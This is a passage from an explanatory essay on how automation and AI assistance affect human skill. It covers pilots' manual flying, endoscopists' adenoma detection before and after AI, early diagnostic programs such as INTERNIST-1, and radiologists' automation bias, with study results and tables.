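The full title of the 2016 paper attributes the erosion to "flight deck automation," but the study's design can't establish this. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, so comparing the fleets doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots get less practice largely because their flights are long and only one of several pilots makes each landing. Automation reduces their practice further by taking over most of the hours in between. Whether or not automation is the main cause, the remedy is much the same.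 Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training in manual skills, or letting long-haul crews fly short routes more often.

### Rules on manual flying

In a January 2013 safety alert, the FAA warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The alert was advisory, but that November the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed, among other exercises. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. The rule covers much of the training that the Air France co-pilots had lacked.

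The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA in January 2016 for not checking whether its advice was working. The FAA did not have a good way to assess pilots' ability to monitor automation and fly by hand, and did not know how often airline pilots flew manually. The criticism was fair, because without this information the FAA could not tell whether its advice had any effect.

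In November 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path. It recommends that airlines have a policy on manual flying, give pilots opportunities to practise it, and teach monitoring as a separate skill. The circular isn't binding, so airlines may choose another approach.

The binding rules on recent experience mostly count take-offs and landings, which are a poor measure of other skills. Before the outward flight to Rio, the more experienced of the Air France co-pilots had last landed an A330 on 9 March 2009, more than eleven weeks earlier. According to BEA, he flew that leg to keep his qualification up to date. The flight gave him a recent landing but no practice in flying the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

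More hand-flying wouldn't prevent every kind of automation accident. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a China Airlines crash in which the first officer was already flying an Airbus A300 by hand when he accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew later engaged the autopilot and did not realise that it was moving the tail surfaces to push the nose up. They needed better knowledge of the automation's modes as well as manual skill.

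Practising manual flying in busy airspace takes attention from other tasks, and simulator time is expensive. Haslbeck and colleagues note that the industry wants to reduce compulsory manual training with each new type of aircraft. Casner and colleagues suggest cheaper computer-based simulators for the thinking skills. These seem a sensible place to start, because a pilot doesn't need a moving cockpit to practise working out which instrument is wrong.

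### Proposals for one pilot in cruise

Manufacturers have also proposed reducing the crew again. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* describes the agency's work on letting a single pilot fly a large airliner during cruise. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022. One pilot would rest away from the controls while the other flew, and both would be present for take-off and landing. Airbus argued that this would let pilots balance work and rest better. Airlines could also put fewer pilots on long flights, which is why unions regard the proposal as a way to cut costs.

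Airbus's plan depends on more automation. According to an industry source in Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), an A350 for such flights would have extra protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that keeps working in more situations than today's. This could prevent some sudden handovers like the one on Air France 447. The remaining handovers would be rarer and would probably happen in more unusual situations, and pilots would have had even less practice for them.

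EASA has become more cautious about reduced-crew operations. In January 2025 it postponed its planned decision on them from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In June 2025 it published the results of a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which concluded that researchers could not currently show that reduced crews were as safe as normal crews. The risks included fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking between pilots (AFM, 2025, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*).

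EASA then paused the work until cockpits improve. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists some of the improvements needed, including systems that manage the pilot's workload and monitor the pilot's health. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years. In May 2026 EASA revised its separate safety bulletin, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), whose recommendations are not mandatory.

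The pilots' unions welcomed the pause. In *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls it a validation of their concerns. The unions' arguments about workload, cross-checking and illness are much like those the American task force rejected in 1981, so it is reasonable to ask why they should carry more weight now.

One reason is that the task force had a long record of flights by two-pilot jets to examine, while no comparable record exists for large airliners with one pilot at the controls in cruise. Going from two crew members to one also removes more backup than going from three to two did. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases of airline crew members becoming incapacitated in flight between 1971 and 1980. They found no fatal accident from known incapacitation on scheduled US flights, and other crew members were there to take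 over. With a single pilot in the cockpit, the aircraft would have to detect the problem and wake the other pilot.

Air France 447 also shows how quickly cruise can become dangerous. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took about twice that long to return to the cockpit. A lone pilot would have had to fly, diagnose the fault and call for help in that time. Having two pilots in the cockpit did not save the flight, but the second pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent. BEA judged that his corrections would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had fully carried them out.

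### Have falling accident rates answered the worry?

Flying has become far safer as automation has spread. Many people therefore dismiss the concern about pilots' skills, arguing that accidents would have increased if pilots were losing abilities that mattered. Automation has surely prevented many crashes by flying accurately for hours and warning crews of danger, and nobody in this debate wants to go back to cockpits without it.

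The accident rate also reflects many other changes, including better engines, weather information, air traffic control and crew training. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* credits the pilots, though ALPA has an obvious interest in doing so. McLucas and colleagues noted that accident rates had dropped as two-pilot jets became common, but declined to infer that one had caused the other. In their figures for the 1970s, the overall accident rate fell dramatically while the rate of fatal accidents hardly changed, so a fall in the total can hide a lack of progress on the worst accidents.

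Even if automation is the main reason the accident rate has fallen, the fall suggests only that automated cockpits are safer than older ones. Airlines have to decide whether pilots in automated cockpits should practise regularly, and the accident rate doesn't show how much difference that makes. Automated cockpits could be safer than anything in the 1970s even without regular practice, and safer still with it. Pilots so seldom have to take over in a serious emergency that a substantial loss of skill might add only one crash in several years, too few to show up in the statistics.

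The pilots in the NASA study may also have flown well by hand because of how they learned to fly. All 16 said they had received considerable training in flying by hand without an autopilot or flight director, and on average they had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce this training. Repeating the tests with pilots who have flown computerised aircraft from the start would show whether they can fly by hand as well.

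## Endoscopists before and after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Loss of skill is easier to study in colonoscopy than in aviation. Many hospitals already record how often their doctors find growths in the bowel that could become cancer, whereas regulators have little data on how well airline pilots fly without automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on such hospital records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths. Experienced doctors found them in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked with it switched off. Researchers still dispute whether the AI caused the fall, and later studies in Norway and Japan did not find one.

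### What the software does

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist looks for polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer over the years. Removing adenomas prevents some of these cancers.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds three adenomas in one patient and none in the next three patients has a rate of 25%. The rate is a widely accepted measure of quality because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

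Detection software analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. Developers train the software on images in which specialists have marked the polyps, so the encoded expertise comes from practising doctors, not retired ones. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the tube and expose the folds that can hide polyps.

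### The Polish study

The four centres began using the software in November and December 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial of AI in cancer screening. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres adopted the software with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

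The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They learned to find polyps long before this software existed, so the study can test whether existing skills erode, but not whether doctors who train with the software fail to develop those skills in the first place (never-skilling).

| Period | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
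|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The 28.4% rate was from before the doctors had ever used AI, but some news reports confused these figures. Fortune (2025), for example, gave 28.4% as the rate with AI, which would mean that doctors had done well with the software and badly once they lost it.

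Adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about six patients in every 100, which is a relative fall of 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. This range accounts for chance differences between the two groups of patients, but not for anything else that changed at the centres.

Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, and found an odds ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Before AI, 226 patients had a detected adenoma and 569 did not, so the odds of detection were about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, or a detection rate of about 21.5%. The adjustment therefore didn't make the fall any smaller.

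Doctors' detection of the most dangerous growths showed no such decline. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but they suggest the doctors were mostly missing less advanced adenomas.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

The patients and the workload both changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for an examination. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. The people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

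Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. They add that six months is too short for experienced doctors' skills to change much for other reasons. But the later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so no adjustment could fully account for it.

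The detection rate with the software on gives further reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. With similar patients and equally good doctors, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be lower than expected without any loss of skill. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less careful whether the software was on or off.

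It is also unclear from the paper whether chance alone put patients in the group without AI, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology. Automatic switching stopped doctors from choosing when to use the software, but staff might still have booked different kinds of patients on different days.

The fall also varied greatly between centres.

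| Centre | Rate before AI | Rate afterwards, software off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why results fell further at some centres than at others. It would explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined results had been unusually high in autumn 2021.

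The doctors differed just as much. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so the headline result depends heavily on them. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the women and the men.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

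Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone who has done colonoscopies for 27 years is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps might search less actively without it.

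This would be automation complacency that persists after the software is turned off, and it would probably be easier to reverse than skill erosion. In the flight-simulation experiments, ten minutes of manual monitoring made volunteers more alert, whereas relearning a skill can take months.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation they call "skill reallocation", in which doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the job. With software detecting polyps, a doctor might spend more effort on exposing the whole lining or on deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure how thoroughly the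 doctors exposed the lining, so it can't show whether they had improved at anything else.

In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The study is a good reason to look for a loss of unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how large or common that loss is.

### Trials in which AI raised detection

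Randomised trials have mostly found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The gain was smaller for advanced growths, with detection rates of 12.7% with AI and 11.5% without.

These results are compatible with the Polish study. The trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI over the same period, while the Polish study compares colonoscopies without AI at two different times. Doctors could do better with the software than without it and still do worse without it than they used to. The Polish figures fit this pattern because the later rate was higher with the software on than off, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

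Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit. If doctors in a trial alternate between working with and without AI, and the AI makes them less attentive when it is off, the comparison group will do worse than doctors who have never used it. In Poland, a comparison of days with and without the software suggests it added 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate, but the rate with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced. Zhou replies that one would have to check each trial's design to see whether its comparison doctors had used AI.

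A large American study avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals did not have the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The agency chose at random which hospitals got the software first.

| Hospitals | Endoscopists | Earlier detection rate | Later detection rate |
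|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with AI | 269 | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 without AI | 547 | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The 54.9% includes colonoscopies in which doctors chose not to use the software. If their unaided performance declined, the decline was too small to cancel out the gain. But the researchers could not measure unaided performance because they did not know which colonoscopies involved AI. They describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, a quarter worried about relying on the software too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

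Other trials have found little or no benefit. ReachMD reports that AI did not significantly raise detection in a German trial with 914 patients in private practices. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial at centres that already found many adenomas, most of the extra adenomas doctors found with AI were tiny. Tiny adenomas seldom become dangerous, so a higher detection rate may prevent fewer cancers than one might expect. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

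### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than an adenoma, because the national registry already records this figure.

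| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

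This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Those doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, and may have paid it little attention. If so, they had no reason to become dependent on it.

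The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A comparison group that had never used AI would have shown how much they would have improved without it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped completely. If AI makes doctors less attentive only while they regularly use it, the effect could disappear once they stop. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, also helped write the Polish team's reply.

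The Japanese evidence fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 endoscopists at one centre for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss of skill, so the study can't rule one out.

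A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In the study, doctors without AI found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger than doctors with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The difference in cancers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study did not assign patients at random, so patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI. In the American study, cancer detection did not differ significantly between hospitals with and without the software.

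Researchers have also begun to study trainees. The University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, which started in February 2026, randomly assigns trainees to learn with or without AI. After a year, it will measure how many adenomas they miss, and then the groups will swap. This is the right design for detecting never-skilling, but with ten participants the trial will detect only a very large effect. A planned experiment listed by MedPath will test whether doctors judge polyps better if the software delays its suggestion to make them think first.

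### Advice on working without AI

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advises hospitals to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, appeared in December 2025, but its members had voted on the recommendations in February, before the Polish study came out. The statement also advises doctors to have basic competence before they use AI and not to rely on it exclusively. Hospitals may consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted effects, and may need a period without it to measure doctors' own ability.

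The statement doesn't specify how often doctors should perform colonoscopies without AI. It also makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with the software or learn the basics first, because there is too little evidence. Like the American aviation regulator's advice on manual flying, it isn't binding.

Other societies have offered less guidance on this problem. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against AI detection, because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain. The World Endoscopy Organization's December 2025 statement, *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, focuses on data protection, legal responsibility and fairness.

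Individual doctors have made more specific proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and to record performance with and without it separately. In another letter about the Polish study, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees. They are especially concerned about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. AI has done little to help doctors find these, so doctors need to be able to spot them themselves even when the software is working.

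If the pooled trials are right, doctors who hold regular sessions without AI will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 during those sessions. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this, but it would exercise only the ability to recognise polyps, not the skill of steering the camera to find them.

Monitoring is cheaper, but a decline in one doctor is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies that the doctor performed without AI before it was introduced, and another 820 performed without it afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors, which would show whether the group was getting worse but not which doctors needed more practice.

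The Veterans Health Administration has enough doctors to test whether they lose skill after using the software. After its study, it decided to buy the software for all its endoscopy units, which do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so it will no longer have hospitals without AI for comparison. It could still switch the software off on a few randomly chosen days each month and compare detection on those days with the same doctors' rates from before they had it. But a difference could also come from a change in patients, and the agency would have needed to leave some hospitals without the software for longer to separate the two.

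## Doctors who check diagnostic software

Colonoscopy software suggests where a doctor should look, but other medical programs suggest a diagnosis, which the doctor has to judge. A team at the University of Pittsburgh began building INTERNIST-1 in the early 1970s to suggest diagnoses across all of internal medicine. Much of its expertise came from one senior physician, Jack Myers, who had just stepped down after 15 years as head of the university's department of medicine. He had not retired, and he worked on the program himself for many years.

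### Putting Jack Myers into a program

Myers, who knew nothing about computer science, worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew nothing about medicine. Myers therefore talked through dozens of difficult published cases, explaining at each step what a finding meant and why he was considering certain diseases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he compared this to psychoanalysis. Some people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box", after Myers's first name.

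The first version of the program failed, partly because Myers had explained too much. To help Pople follow him, he had included anatomy and physiology that a diagnostician seldom thinks about consciously. Pople put these details into the program, which ran very slowly and got stuck in loops.

Myers had a photographic memory, but he chose not to rely on it for the second version. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the team listed a finding under a disease only if two separate groups of doctors had reported it in their own patients. Myers and other senior clinicians still used their judgement to set most of the "evoking strengths", numbers from 0 to 5 for how strongly a finding suggests a disease.

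*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program turned these numbers into a score. Jaundice had an evoking strength of 1 for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, so it added 4 points to that disease's score. Spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin had a strength of 2 and added 10. If the patient had no fever, the program subtracted 15 points, because most people with the disease have one. It also subtracted between 2 and 40 points for each finding the disease couldn't explain. The program treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

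By 1982 the program covered more than 500 diseases. On 19 difficult cases from a medical journal, it did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough to use with patients.

### The oracle and the passive doctor

An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's fixed vocabulary, type it in and watch the program work. Miller and Masarie, who had both worked on the project, criticised this arrangement in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They objected to a model in which a baffled doctor hands over the case and waits passively for a verdict, and they thought its ambition had contributed to doctors' reluctance to use such programs.

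Miller later pointed out that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. The doctor may also know things the program can't take into account. For example, INTERNIST-1 had no good way to record the order in which symptoms appeared, which can distinguish appendicitis from a chronic bowel disease.

Miller and Masarie's successor program, Quick Medical Reference, ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions within seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter their own diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. Used this way, the program checked the doctor's diagnosis, so the doctor still had to make one and kept practising that skill.

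The project also had to reduce its dependence on Myers. When INTERNIST-1 got a confirmed case wrong, he usually did what the team called an "autopsy on the system" to look for gaps in its knowledge. When Pople designed a more sophisticated version in the 1980s, Myers replied that he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred to give.

Other people could take over most of this work because the sources were public and the team had written down its method. In the early 1990s, Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave clinicians at seven distant sites the same instructions and 109 articles about one kidney condition, and the clinicians produced very similar disease profiles. The test covered only one disease, but makers of rule-based programs in industry had rarely been able to replace a retired expert by giving other people documents to read.

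### Abdominal pain in Leeds

At about the same time, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program for a much smaller problem, sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions from the patient's symptoms. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program did significantly worse with clinicians' estimates of how often each symptom occurred in each condition than with figures from patients' records.

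A diagnostic program that uses one hospital's figures can give poor advice at another. Suppose 30 of 100 patients at one hospital have appendicitis and 70 have harmless pain. A certain kind of tenderness occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 24 patients and 14, so a patient with this tenderness has a 24 in 38 chance of appendicitis, or 63%. At a second hospital, where family doctors refer only the worst cases, half the patients might have appendicitis, and the same tenderness would mean an 80% chance. A program with the first hospital's figures would still put the chance at 63%. Hasman describes this problem and adds that doctors in different places also interpreted the same terms differently, which could make the program dangerous.

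The Leeds doctors improved during the trial, but the improvement faded after it ended. De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1974), in *Human and Computer-aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reported that the program was right in 91.5% of 552 cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%. During the trial, the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. It rose back towards 36% after the trial ended in August 1972.

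The doctors did not keep their improvement, whereas the customer-support agents kept at least some of theirs during outages. This isn't skill erosion, since there is no sign that the doctors ended up worse than they started. De Dombal and colleagues thought the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of collecting information for the computer.

Adams, Chan and colleagues later tried to separate these effects in a trial of 16,737 patients at eight British centres (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). At some centres, they gave different groups of junior doctors different kinds of help.

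| Help for the doctors | Correct first diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 45.7% |
| Structured forms for recording symptoms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on their results | 68% or more |

The paper forms alone accounted for more than half of the gain between the first row and the third. Doctors also became more willing to commit to a diagnosis. The share of cases in which the first doctor wrote none down fell from 14% to 2%.

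Adams and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to make decisions. They thought this hadn't happened, but the trial had no final period without the computer, which would have been the best way to find out.

Most hospitals never used the program enough to depend on it. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) found that only two of seven districts in north-west England still used it routinely after a 12-month trial. The program took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considered far too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors may also not realize they need help. In a study of a different program, for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of these were correct.

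### Experiments with wrong advice

Later software offered suggestions whether or not the doctor asked for them. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity, for example, print a suggested interpretation on the tracing. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 junior doctors read tracings with and without these suggestions.

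| The computer's suggestion | Findings read correctly without it | Findings read correctly with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The suggestions helped overall. The drop in accuracy from incorrect suggestions could have been due to chance, but those suggestions clearly influenced the doctors. Doctors who saw an incorrect suggestion agreed with it 67.7% of the time, while those who did not see it made the same mistake 34.6% of the time.

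Experience gives some protection. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and rate how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

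| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The novices rated the mammograms almost as accurately as the experts when the software's suggestions were correct. The difference between them became clear only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the experts then gave the right rating less than half the time. But according to Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists did not also read the images without AI. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy the suggestions caused.

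A smaller experiment made that comparison with a real AI product. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

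When the AI marked something harmless, however, the readers correctly dismissed 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. Automation bias should have had the opposite effect. The readers may have been reassured when the AI marked nothing but sceptical when it marked something. Or they may have been less inclined to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would have reduced both detection and false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the order could have contributed.

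These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but not how often it does so in a clinic. Doctors in a clinic have more at stake because patients could be harmed, and they can look at older images or ask a colleague. But they also encounter errors much less often than in the tests, and the flight-simulation experiments suggest that people check less when a system is consistently reliable. The laboratory results could therefore be too high or too low.

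Some evidence comes from ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 Swedish primary-care patients whom software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 cases, and doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors. As a result, 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need. The study doesn't show how many such mistakes the same doctors would have made without the software.

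### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

Patients' outcomes depend on both the software and the doctors who use it, and a large trial suggests that the combination can work well. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The software assessed each woman's images, assigned them to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises the earlier results, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI and screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms.

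*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screenings or within two years of the last one. They are often aggressive, and some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
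|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist welcomes a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish that reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and they narrowly succeeded.

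The rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have done harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which.

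The trial also did not test how well the radiologists read without AI after getting used to it. They had moderate to high experience, so the results may not apply to a clinic staffed by novices.

### Better results with weaker checking

A radiologist can get worse at catching the software's mistakes even as the two together find more cancers. In a hypothetical example, the software marks 850 of 1,000 cancers and misses the other 150.

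| | Found among the 850 marked | Found among the 150 missed | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 640 | 100 | 740 |
| Radiologist with software | 800 | 50 | 850 |

With the software, the radiologist finds half as many of the cancers the software misses as they would alone. But the software misses few, and its marks help the radiologist find 160 cancers they would have overlooked, so the total found rises by 110. At the same rates, the software would have to miss about 36% of cancers before the radiologist would find more alone.

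The software might miss that many in a group of patients unlike those in its training data, or after a hospital changes its X-ray machines. A hospital that looks only at its overall results could overlook the problem, because good results in other patients would hide it. It would do better to count separately how many of the software's misses its radiologists catch. The MASAI arrangement also keeps a second reader for high-risk images, which protects patients without depending on each radiologist's alertness.

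### Will trainees learn to disagree?

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were better than novices at rejecting wrong suggestions, presumably because they had read thousands of mammograms themselves. The debate about medical training is largely about whether doctors who start with AI will develop the same judgement.

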